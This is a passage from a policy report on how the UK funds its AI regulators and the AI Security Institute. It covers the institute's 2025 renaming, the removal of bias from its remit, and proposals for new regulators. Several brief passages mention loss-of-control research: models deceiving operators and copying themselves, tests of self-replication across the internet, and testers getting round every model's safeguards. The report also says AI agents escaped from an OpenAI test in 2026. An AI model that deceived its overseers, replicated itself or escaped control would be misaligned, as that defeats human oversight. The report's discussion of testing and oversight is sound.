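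The MPs could have made a fairer comparison within government, between the regulators and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services. They welcomed the incubator in their report but did not compare its funding with the regulators'. The National Audit Office expected the incubator to need about £101 million over five years, or £20 million a year, while the regulators' £10 million came to £5 million a year. Ministers were therefore planning to spend four times as much each year on one team that helps departments use AI as on preparing 14 regulators to oversee it.

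The committee's better evidence came from people who knew the regulators' finances:

- Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, said the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash cap for many years. If ministers wanted Ofcom to do more on AI, it would need new resources.
- The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethics in public bodies, had heard from some regulators that tight budgets limited how fast and how widely they could deal with AI.
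- A House of Lords committee had found in February 2024 that some regulators seemed too short of money to do their existing work well.

However, the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom told the MPs they were well placed to respond to AI in their fields. The two sets of evidence are compatible, since a regulator can cope today and still need money for extra work. But the MPs did not estimate what that extra work would cost. They asked for further support "commensurate to the scale of the task" and left the next government to agree the amount with the regulators. They also wanted ministers to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry to supplement or replace Treasury money for AI work, but did not specify which companies would pay.

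Labour had won the election by the time the government replied. The reply appears in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the original report. In the passage Burges Salmon quoted, ministers said they were "committed to ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources". They also promised funding for regulators' AI capabilities, but Burges Salmon's summary gives no amount.

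According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers would also support regulators through the Regulatory Innovation Office and advice services such as the AI and Digital Hub. Both were meant mainly to help innovators.

Ministers accepted the MPs' principle without saying whether £10 million was enough. Neither Burges Salmon nor SCL records a reply from ministers about the levy. The first figure for regulators, £2.7 million, came eight months later.

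### Catastrophic risk and present harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how data about them is used, organised the letter. The signatories complained that ministers had excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the agenda focused on remote dangers from systems built by companies that hoped to shape the rules. The harms they cited included workers losing their jobs because of an algorithm and lenders profiling people by postcode.

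The signatories objected to the summit's guest list and agenda, but did not ask ministers to move the taskforce's £100 million. Their letter is good evidence that many groups felt ignored, but weaker evidence about how the government divided its money.

A later minister, Narayan, largely accepted their description. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Bletchley was "a very insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk" and the opportunities of AI. He praised Sunak's government for holding the summit, but preferred the one he had just attended in India, where he said 250,000 people took part and governments talked about child safety and violence against women and girls. He did not point to any matching change in spending.

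The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a more detailed case in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, four days before ministers announced the £10 million. The committee traced how the government's priorities had shifted during 2023. As the taskforce turned towards frontier risks, ministers closed the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI, and disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

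Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the peers that ministers had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute thought big technology companies had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk. But in February 2024 the government cited the backing of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as a point in favour of its policy.

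The peers agreed that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Their main worry was that Britain would miss the commercial benefits of AI and come to depend on a few overseas companies, and most of their proposals dealt with computing power, skills and university spin-outs rather than enforcement. They also wanted faster action on immediate dangers such as cybercrime, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, and better safeguards against bias.

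The peers thought fears of a threat to all human life were exaggerated, and judged such a disaster highly unlikely within ten years. They took smaller catastrophes more seriously. They thought it "naïve" to rely on a few companies' voluntary promises, and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. They also asked AISI to take on more work by developing ways to find and reduce societal risks, and asked ministers to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise it.

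A few months later, the Commons committee similarly thought policy should focus mainly on "the here and now" but should not ignore existential risk.

The Lords report also contains the best figures for AISI's early budget. In December 2023 Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the peers that the institute had £35.5 million for 2023–24, which left £64.5 million of the two-year £100 million for 2024–25. About 87% of the first year's budget was capital, leaving under £5 million for day-to-day spending, less than a third of the EHRC's annual grant. This supports the view that most of AISI's money could not easily have paid for investigators or lawyers.

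Camrose also expected AISI to have about £400 million up to the end of the decade. Later plans came to £406 million, before the extra £120 million of October 2026. The criticism of 2023 and 2024 seems to have changed how ministers talked about AI more than what they planned to spend on the institute.

Professor Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers that the work had stayed balanced although the rhetoric had changed. The peers noted projects that supported her claim, including a £400,000 competition to make AI fairer and a programme to help businesses adopt AI. The competition shows that ministers had not forgotten about bias, but it cost about 1% of AISI's budget for that year.

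Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, defended the order of priorities. He saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and thought the government should deal with that before turning to the opportunities. Camrose conceded that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk, and hoped to give safety and innovation equal emphasis in future. He said ministers had closed the two advisory bodies to become more agile, and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

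The science secretary, Donelan (2024), replied formally in April 2024. She compared AISI's £100 million with the more than £3.5 billion that the government had put into AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion for computing and £290 million for skills. AISI accounted for about 3% of that total, so she had a good answer to peers who thought safety was crowding out economic opportunity.

That total did not answer the open letter, because none of the items Donelan listed in it paid a regulator to investigate anyone. Someone whom a lender's software had treated unfairly would have gained little from it. She came closer to an answer when she described the government's new register of AI risks, which covered bias as well as catastrophes, and AISI's plans to study societal harms. Both gave present harms some official attention, but recording or studying a risk does not in itself get anyone a remedy.

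The argument later extended from funding to legislation. In October 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how AI affects society, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He expected the promised AI bill to cover what the government called "tomorrow's models, not today's", and so to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. He complained that ministers had narrowed AISI's remit from safety to security and dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. Like the peers, he wanted AISI to pay more attention to present harms.

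### A policy that depends on its regulators

The EHRC had raised the third objection in mid-2023, in its response to the white paper. It broadly supported the plan to use existing regulators, but said that the safeguards for equality and human rights were inadequate and that it could not expand its work on AI without more government money. It repeated both complaints in April 2024.

Its director of policy and human rights, Anna Boaden, told peers in November 2023 that the commission had "a lot of will but not a huge amount of resource" (transcript in House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). She said the commission's budget had fallen by about 30% in real terms over ten years, less than the 35% Stephenson later gave. She expected court cases about AI to cost far more than the commission could afford.

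Boaden did not think the EHRC's powers were too weak, although it had not yet tested them on AI developers. Boaden saw bigger problems in the EHRC's money and expertise, and in the burden of proof. A person who suspects discrimination has to make the case, even though the developers of the system responsible may not fully understand it themselves.

The other three regulators at the session were more comfortable:

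- Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom said it had put together a world-class team, partly because as an independent regulator it could set its own salaries.
- Stephen Almond of the ICO said it could attract good people through its mission even though companies paid more.
- Hayley Fletcher of the CMA said it had a specialist data unit with machine learning expertise.

Fletcher's evidence also shows that money and powers are separate problems, because hiring more data scientists does not help much if they cannot get the information they need. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the CMA had written to the peers about limits on its ability to interrogate AI systems, and had sounded less confident than Fletcher did in person. Fletcher replied that the CMA had the tools it needed so far, but accepted that there were some limits.

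The Lords committee therefore asked for more than money. It thought ministers were relying on regulators while being "too slow to give them the tools". It wanted stronger powers for some regulators to investigate and punish, quicker funding for the central teams that would support regulators, and a legal review of who is liable when AI causes harm. Two days after the announcement, *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (Tarran, 2024) asked whether the £10 million would satisfy critics who had called the government too slow. The money could have satisfied them only in part, because ministers had offered funding for research and tools but no new powers.

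Ministers had earlier announced a smaller sum, £2 million in September 2023, for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to develop the AI and Digital Hub. The EHRC, the regulator that most needed money, was not a member of the forum.

In her reply to the peers, Donelan agreed that regulators needed the right resources and accepted that the £10 million would not be a "fix all" solution. She also repeated the plan to explore more flexible pay for specialists, which McLean had recommended. However, the EHRC would still have needed a larger grant to pay higher salaries.

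Donelan went further on regulators' powers. Early findings suggested that the law did not place responsibility for AI risks on the companies best able to reduce them. A business that used someone else's model could be "on the hook" for faults that arose during training and that it could not fix, while regulators could find it hard to hold the developer to account. Donelan promised more work on liability and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. She thus answered the peers directly and conceded much of their case. The follow-up was poor, since the government seems never to have completed an overall review.

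Birtwistle still saw the problem in October 2025, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well" and that regulators had neither the resources nor the powers to deal with it. He was particularly concerned that no regulator is specifically responsible for recruitment or for much of the public sector, including benefits and tax administration. The EHRC and the ICO can act in those fields, but they also cover the rest of the economy. Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton added that the sector regulators would need retraining.

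The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) judged the white paper on coverage, regulators' capability and the urgency of the government's response. Extra money for an existing regulator would improve its capability but not fill a gap between regulators' remits. Birtwistle also worried that the government was putting conflicting pressure on regulators by asking them to support growth and promising to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%.

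Narayan gave the fullest defence of the arrangement in February 2026, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI "complements" the regulators. Its staff study models before release and help developers reduce the risks, and regulators then enforce the law once organisations are using the products. AISI also talks to Ofcom, which can use what it learns to intervene earlier. He thought this suited a general-purpose technology better than approving each product in advance, as happens with medicines.

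That is a coherent reason to fund both kinds of body, but it does not show that the regulators have enough money for their half of the work. Narayan's evidence on that point came mainly from Ofcom, which had hired many more machine learning engineers. Ofcom was the regulator he knew best and one of the best funded.

When Onwurah asked him whether every regulator had looked for gaps in how it dealt with AI harms, he could not speak for those outside his department. He said he would "hope" that the equalities regulator considered harm from AI as well as from other sources. He accepted that some routes to redress worked much better than others and that the government had to improve the weaker ones. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked about rights over automated decisions, he said much depended on how well they were enforced.

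Narayan, the AI minister, thus answered the objection for Ofcom but not for the EHRC. This was partly because he did not control the EHRC's grant, which came from another department, even though some of his policy's costs fell on that budget.

### More for regulators, not less for AISI

| Critic | Request for regulators | View of AISI or frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | No specific sum | Objected to the summit's agenda and guest list |
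| EHRC, 2023 | More money | No objection to AISI's budget |
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024 | Stronger powers for some and faster central support | Wanted wider expertise and mandatory tests |
| House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024 | More money, perhaps from a levy | Wanted better access to models |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | More resources and powers, and fewer gaps | Objected to the narrower remit |

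None of these critics asked ministers to cut AISI's budget and give the money to regulators. The Lords came closest, because they wanted ministers to "prioritise funding decisions" that supported responsible innovation and socially beneficial uses of AI. If ministers had reallocated money as the Lords advised, universities and start-ups would probably have gained more than the EHRC.

Most of the critics could therefore have accepted the whole case for AISI and still wanted more money for the regulators. Someone who thinks the total budget is fixed would see a conflict between the two, because more money for one body would mean less for another. However, the Treasury's limits on moving capital made such a transfer difficult.

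### How strong is the case for AISI's budget?

The argument from skills is good. By April 2024 AISI had recruited 30 technical experts with a combined 168 years of experience in frontier AI, an average of 5.6 years each. Ofcom also had skilled staff, but Teh described their strengths as language processing and computer vision, including software that estimates a user's age from their face. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires different specialists and much tighter security.

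A single team also makes sense for this work. If ministers had split the £100 million equally among 14 regulators, each would have had about £7 million over two years. Several might have paid for similar tests of the same model, and none could have afforded a team on AISI's scale. Developers would probably have been less willing to show an unreleased model to 14 organisations than to one.

The severity of the risks is another reason to spend early. The Lords committee defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 1,000 people in the UK and does tens of billions of pounds of financial damage. If a catastrophe would cost £20 billion, a budget of £50 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of one by a quarter of a percentage point (£20 billion × 0.0025 = £50 million). The necessary reduction would be smaller if the deaths were counted too.

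Nobody knows whether AISI, which cannot block a release, lowers the risk by that much. But the peers found no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe, so the government could not safely wait for a warning before it started hiring. Now that AI agents have escaped from an OpenAI test, in the summer of 2026, the early start looks wiser than it did to some critics in 2023.

The same kind of calculation can favour enforcement. A biased hiring tool does far less damage than a catastrophe, but it is much more likely that employers are using one. Investigators may therefore be worth funding even if the case for frontier testing is strong.

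Ministers' defenders can also point out that most of the main regulators are funded by fees, though the EHRC is not. But the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that the government caps Ofcom's overall spending through the Spending Review, even though companies pay the fees. Dawes's complaint was that Ofcom could not simply charge companies more and hire whom it liked. DSIT later expected Ofcom's income to rise substantially, so the cap was not a permanent barrier.

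Some critics thought AISI itself was too weak. The MPs praised its "impressive and growing team" but were alarmed by reports that it was struggling to access models before release. They thought the institute would fail in its mission and lose the public's trust if developers launched new models without the promised tests. In the committee's press release, carried by WiredGov, they called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access and report their reasons.

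Labour ministers declined to publish many of the details in January 2025 because the information was commercially sensitive, according to Burges Salmon. Wiggin reports that they instead confirmed they would legislate to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. That would have made the institute more secure, but a company could still have refused to co-operate.

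By February 2026 the plan had lost support. Onwurah reminded Narayan that AISI's testers had got round the safeguards of every system they examined for its December 2025 report, then asked whether the government still meant to put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan replied that AISI already had better access to unreleased models than any similar body. He said he had "seen no reason" to change its design but would keep the question under review.

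## What the institute works on, and its 2025 change of name

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and said its work would stay the same. Michael Birtwistle's complaint that ministers had dropped bias from AISI's agenda stems from this announcement. Bias had been part of the institute's original remit, but by the spring of 2024 its researchers had turned mostly to other subjects, so the announcement changed the remit more than the work.

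### Bias in the original remit

In 2023 Rishi Sunak promised that the institute would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In the founding paper that November, the UK government listed four areas for AISI's first tests:

- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model could help someone mount cyber-attacks, run disinformation campaigns or make weapons.
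- Societal impacts: psychological and privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy.
- System safety and security: how easily an attacker could get round a model's safeguards.
- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The government expected the harms AI was already causing to increase as more organisations adopted it. It wanted AISI to test models for these harms before and after release, partly by studying usage data and incident reports. It also suggested that AISI might build tools to check training data for bias or to verify that a system complied with UK rules. The EHRC could have used either tool in an investigation, but the government gave them only as examples of possible work.

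AISI did do some research on bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described two experiments. In the first, its researchers repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues of stereotypes in AI-generated images, using a newer and wider range of models. The newer models produced better pictures, but their pictures still showed the stereotypes. Some still responded to a request for "a poor white person" with faces that were mostly not white.

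The second experiment was AISI's own. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They tested whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. One of the teenagers liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, 93% of the model's recommendations were for a career in diplomacy and only 4% for work as a historian. If they were less affluent, the shares were 13% and 74%.

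That is a large difference, and the method would suit an equality regulator because it isolates the effect of one personal characteristic. But AISI published figures for only one example and did not name the model, so the experiment doesn't show how common such bias is. The Equality Act also doesn't protect social class, so a comparison of boys and girls, for which AISI gave no figures, would have been more useful to the EHRC.

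By then AISI had already said that its next studies of societal impacts would concentrate on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. In April 2024, ten months before the change of name, it tested several publicly available models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* lists the subjects of those tests as cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias.

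AISI also paid outside researchers to study wider social risks. In May 2024 ministers announced up to £8.5 million for this work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The institute asked for research on the effects of using AI across society, beyond the capabilities of individual models, in its call for applications, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*.

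More than 300 teams applied and 20 won, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. At up to £200,000 each, the 20 grants could cost at most £4 million, less than half the sum ministers had announced. The winners proposed to study, among other things:

- AI risk training for trade union members
- disinformation during security incidents
- the use of AI agents in judicial decisions
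- privacy risks from wearable devices, and from AI that works out where a photograph was taken

No project had "bias" or "discrimination" in its title, although a team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities was studying the ethics of AI in the public sector and may well have dealt with these issues. AISI published the list of projects under its new name, so ministers had not used the renaming to cancel its social research.

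### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

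The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Ministers also planned to ban owning AI tools optimised to make such images. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI.

Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. AISI would share the results with Britain's allies but not with the public. Earlier in the speech, he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly AI could advance.

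In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained why bias was left out. He said AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He had a point, because scientists can't settle alone what counts as fair, such as whether a hiring tool should select equal shares of men and women or only treat equally qualified applicants alike. But AISI's careers experiment had not required its researchers to make that choice. They measured a difference and could leave courts, regulators or ministers to decide whether it was acceptable.

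On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* that the government mentioned no financial terms and said it would seek similar partnerships with other companies. The government also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to estimate how people are using AI across the economy.

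The government's Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, negotiated the agreement. Still, Anthropic was now both a partner in the government's growth plans and a company whose models the government tested for danger. The two roles could conflict if AISI found something embarrassing. There is no sign that the agreement softened AISI's findings, since AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had got round the safeguards of every system they examined.

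### Bias, defence and American politics

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected most strongly. Birtwistle told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that the public could turn against the technology if ministers ignored such risks. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared that the largest internet platforms would decide what data to train models on, without democratic scrutiny.

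AI Now, an American research institute, was more concerned about the new link with the Ministry of Defence. It saw the change as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It argued that using the models this way could itself threaten national security, because they are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

Others were less concerned about the new name. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the important thing was for AISI to continue its work, whatever its name, and that safety and security went together (MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

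There is a decent practical case for a narrower remit. As the government argued in the founding paper, only governments can run some national security tests, because outsiders lack the necessary secret knowledge. University researchers can study bias in any model on public sale, as Bianchi and colleagues did. AISI had only a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and could not study everything. But its staff could examine some models before release, which few university researchers could. A team that found discrimination then might persuade the developer to correct it before thousands of employers built products on the model.

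Many observers linked the new name to American politics. Axios (2025) reported the change alongside the Trump administration's move away from AI safety, and quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Washington. Both governments had refused to sign the summit's declaration that same week, although British ministers said their objections concerned global governance and national security.

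The timing fits this explanation, and so does the mention of freedom of speech. In 2023 the government listed disinformation and effects on democracy among AISI's research areas, but not freedom of speech. Ministers had little reason to rule out work AISI wasn't doing unless they wanted to reassure someone, perhaps American politicians who associated AI safety with censorship. This is an inference, since Kyle gave only domestic and security reasons for the change.

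Meyer also suggested, wrongly, that AISI no longer seemed to be studying the possibility of humans losing control of AI. In Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how it might happen.

### Did the work stay the same?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", although the government called the announcement a "reset" in the same document. Ten days later he went further, telling Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

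The best evidence on both claims is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025), a technology trade association, discussed in early May. Compared with the founding paper, it shows these changes:

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Two of the six risk areas |
| Other crime | Not a separate area | A risk area of its own |
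| Loss of control | Included | A risk area, with further teams on control and alignment |
| Safeguards | Included | Included, under solutions |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | A risk area, called human influence |
| Wider effects of AI on society | Part of societal impacts | A risk area, called societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Not included |

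Most of the programme continued and became more detailed. AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of models' cyber skills, and 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It had also begun testing whether models would help with crimes such as embezzlement. A second model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. AISI acknowledged that the crime tests covered only text and single questions, so they would miss a criminal who coaxed help from a model over a long conversation.

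AISI still planned to study advice about careers. In the 2023 experiment, its researchers had looked at whether a model's advice depended on a teenager's sex or class. In the agenda, they instead wanted to know whether advice on careers, health or relationships improved or harmed people's wellbeing, which they could find out without comparing boys with girls.

Meanwhile AISI expanded its other social research. It described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, and in July the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* set out the team's four priorities:

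- people relying too heavily on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid
- emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets when many AI agents trade at once

Several of these are present harms. The team also cited chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, and criminals who made intimate images of people without their consent. These images resemble the sexualised deepfakes that the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about. AISI stopped working on discrimination, but it kept or added harms that fit more easily under crime, health or the stability of important systems, so it did not give up present harms in favour of future ones.

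The grants followed a similar pattern. Three weeks after the renaming, the AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund for research on subjects including cyber-attacks and misuse. By July the fund was also supporting research on the four societal priorities. Researchers could propose other topics relevant to safe and secure AI, so the rules did not strictly exclude a study of bias, but an applicant would have had to explain how it fitted the institute's remit.

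AISI's later publications cover much the same topics. In December 2025 its researchers published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and in May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included societal resilience. In June it still gave human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas, but not bias. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who had led its early work on societal impacts, was its research director.

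Kyle was mostly right that the work would not change, because AISI was doing little on bias by then. But he was wrong about AISI's history, since the founding paper clearly included bias in the remit and AISI had presented its bias experiments as an achievement only a year before he spoke.

The renaming still made it harder for AISI to return to the subject. Under the old remit, a researcher who noticed that a new model treated women worse than men could have proposed a study as part of the institute's normal work. The researcher would now have to explain why AISI should do something a minister had publicly ruled out.

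### What regulators received in its place

In his letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle said work on bias would go to two DSIT programmes. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the £400,000 competition whose winners the EHRC advised. The other was the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check and show that a system works as it should.

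Both programmes were older than the new name, so neither replaced the work AISI had stopped doing. The competition paid for tools to reduce bias, and the assurance work encouraged organisations to adopt AI responsibly, but neither made anyone responsible for testing frontier models for discrimination. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no answer by the time his article appeared.

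Kyle did not offer any regulator money or new duties in the letter or in his statement to Parliament. The EHRC's grant fell slightly in the financial year that began that April. Ministers did not present the AI Capability Fund, which followed later in 2025, as compensation for AISI's narrower remit.

The EHRC already enforced equality law and the ICO already enforced data protection law. AISI had never had the power to do either, so regulators did not need new duties to deal with biased AI after the 2025 change. But regulators lost a possible source of evidence. If an employer's hiring tool runs on a frontier model and is biased, it would help the EHRC to know whether the bias comes from the model or from the employer's data. AISI could have found out by testing the model directly.

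The EHRC would find it much harder to do this itself. It would have to pay for the specialists and arrange its own access to models before release, and developers have little reason to give that access to a body that might take them to court.

AISI had promised in 2023 to share its findings with regulators where appropriate. In its 2025 agenda, it described three ways of having an effect: informing policymakers and security agencies, helping to write international standards, and working with developers. It did not mention regulators in any of them. That July, however, the societal resilience team listed regulators among those who could use its proposals.

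Regulators can get help from AISI in a few ways, such as by using Inspect, its free software for building and running tests of AI models. Inspect is most useful to a body such as Ofcom, which has engineers who could design their own tests. At the EHRC, where the staff who worked on AI spent only part of their time on it, someone would first have to learn how to design them.

Andrew Breeze and Kanishka Narayan both mentioned Ofcom's contacts with AISI to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. These contacts seem to depend on good relations between the two bodies rather than on any duty to share information.

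The clearest joint project is with the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law. Its science and research centre and a partner, Emlyn Square, won one of the 20 grants to study the safe use of AI in high-hazard environments. The results could help inspectors judge whether a site such as a chemical plant is using AI safely. The grant was worth at most £200,000, or 0.3% of AISI's annual budget.

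AISI does not mention lending staff to regulators in its agenda or in its description of its work. Its links with security bodies are much closer. Besides the joint team with the Home Office, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify the most harmful ways attackers could use AI. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in June 2026, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

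A similar team with the EHRC would answer Kyle's objection to scientists deciding what counts as discrimination. AISI's researchers would measure how a model treats different groups, and the commission's lawyers would decide whether the result mattered under the Equality Act.

### A role beyond the frontier companies

An interruption to AISI's access to new models has since provided a different argument for a broader role. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that November that the episode showed it could no longer take early access for granted. If the new name was meant to please Washington, it did little to protect that access.

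They argued that AISI should prove its value in ways that depend less on the leading AI companies. Their first proposal was to make it the centre of Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test other organisations' systems. They envisaged three steps:

1. The government would keep funding Inspect so that it could become the standard testing software, which would lower costs for new firms.
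2. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for the government, especially in critical infrastructure.
3. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits testing organisations, would certify the firms that met them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the AI assurance industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They cited a government estimate that it could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That would be almost a twentyfold increase, so the estimate is better read as an ambition than a forecast. The day after their article, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wrote that Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance.

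They also wanted AISI to work with ARIA, the agency for high-risk research, on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They thought AISI was well placed to act as an honest broker on such technical questions because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

The assurance proposal could help regulators considerably. The ICO can now require a company to pay for an outside expert's report on its AI system, and a list of certified firms would make it easier to find a competent expert. The EHRC could also use these firms if it had the money. AISI would then improve bias tests without running them or ruling on the results.

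Cavanaugh and Camilleri mainly had government purchasing and private contracts in mind. They accepted that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit even for these uses. If the new requirements covered only security, a certified firm might be very good at breaking into a system but not know how to test it for sex discrimination. Ministers would have to put bias back into the remit, or ask the EHRC and the ICO to write that part of the requirements.

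They also warned against overstretching AISI's technical staff and said it should not become a research funder. That is sensible advice for an organisation with just over a hundred technical staff, but following it would mean giving up the grants, which paid for AISI's clearest piece of joint work with a regulator.

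## Whether to fund existing regulators or create a new one

During 2026, regulators, MPs and peers put forward three main proposals for changing how Britain oversees AI:

- Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, wanted ministers to fund the existing regulators properly and pay them to work together.
- The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a single AI regulator under a broad AI Bill.
- The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted a regulator for frontier AI, separate from AISI.

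| | Fund existing regulators | Single AI regulator | Frontier AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Those that current law already reaches | Human rights harms from any AI, and loss of control | Dangers from the most capable models |
| New powers | None | Bans, prior approval, codes of practice and penalties | Access to models, incident reports and a power to stop releases |
| Likely funding | Taxes for the EHRC, mostly fees for the others | Taxes and approval fees | Charges on developers |
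| Effect on AISI | None | The regulator would need AISI's testers or its own | AISI stays a research body |
| Effect on existing regulators | More staff | Shared cases and possible overlap | Little change |
| Illustrative annual cost | Up to £37 million | £44 million, plus approvals | £10 million to £18 million |

Neither committee gave a cost for its regulator in its report summary, so the last row is based on the staff numbers and pay assumed below.

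### More money for the bodies that exist

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked three regulators whether AI needed its own regulator, like the one for medicines. Stephenson replied that the government should first make sure existing regulators were "sufficiently funded and funded to be able to work together" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She accepted that less well regulated fields, such as social security, might need additional rules.

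Working together takes staff time, which is scarce at the EHRC. The commission is not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum but has worked with it on a one-off project about fairness in AI. In 2024 the Commons science committee wanted joint investigations, a simpler way to refer cases and more information sharing. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* that this would amount to an AI regulator "in all but name".

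If a rejected job applicant complained to the ICO about a hiring tool, the ICO could use its new power to make the company pay for a technical report, then pass the findings to the EHRC for a discrimination case. Each regulator would do the part it is good at, provided the law let them share the report and the EHRC had staff who could understand it.

Giving all 13 regulators an enforcement unit like the one costed earlier for the EHRC, at £2.7 million a year each, would cost about £35 million a year. A joint team of 20 people at £80,000 each, plus 30% for offices and computers, would add £2.1 million. The main attraction of Stephenson's approach is that the chancellor could provide this money in a Budget without waiting for a new Act.

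But some gaps are in the law. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in evidence published by UK Parliament that very few rules applied to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI. Stephenson gave the example of live facial recognition, which was first used in 2016 and which the government was only starting to consider regulating a decade later. More investigators at the EHRC could have challenged particular police forces sooner, but they could not have written the missing rules.

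### Lord Holmes's AI authority

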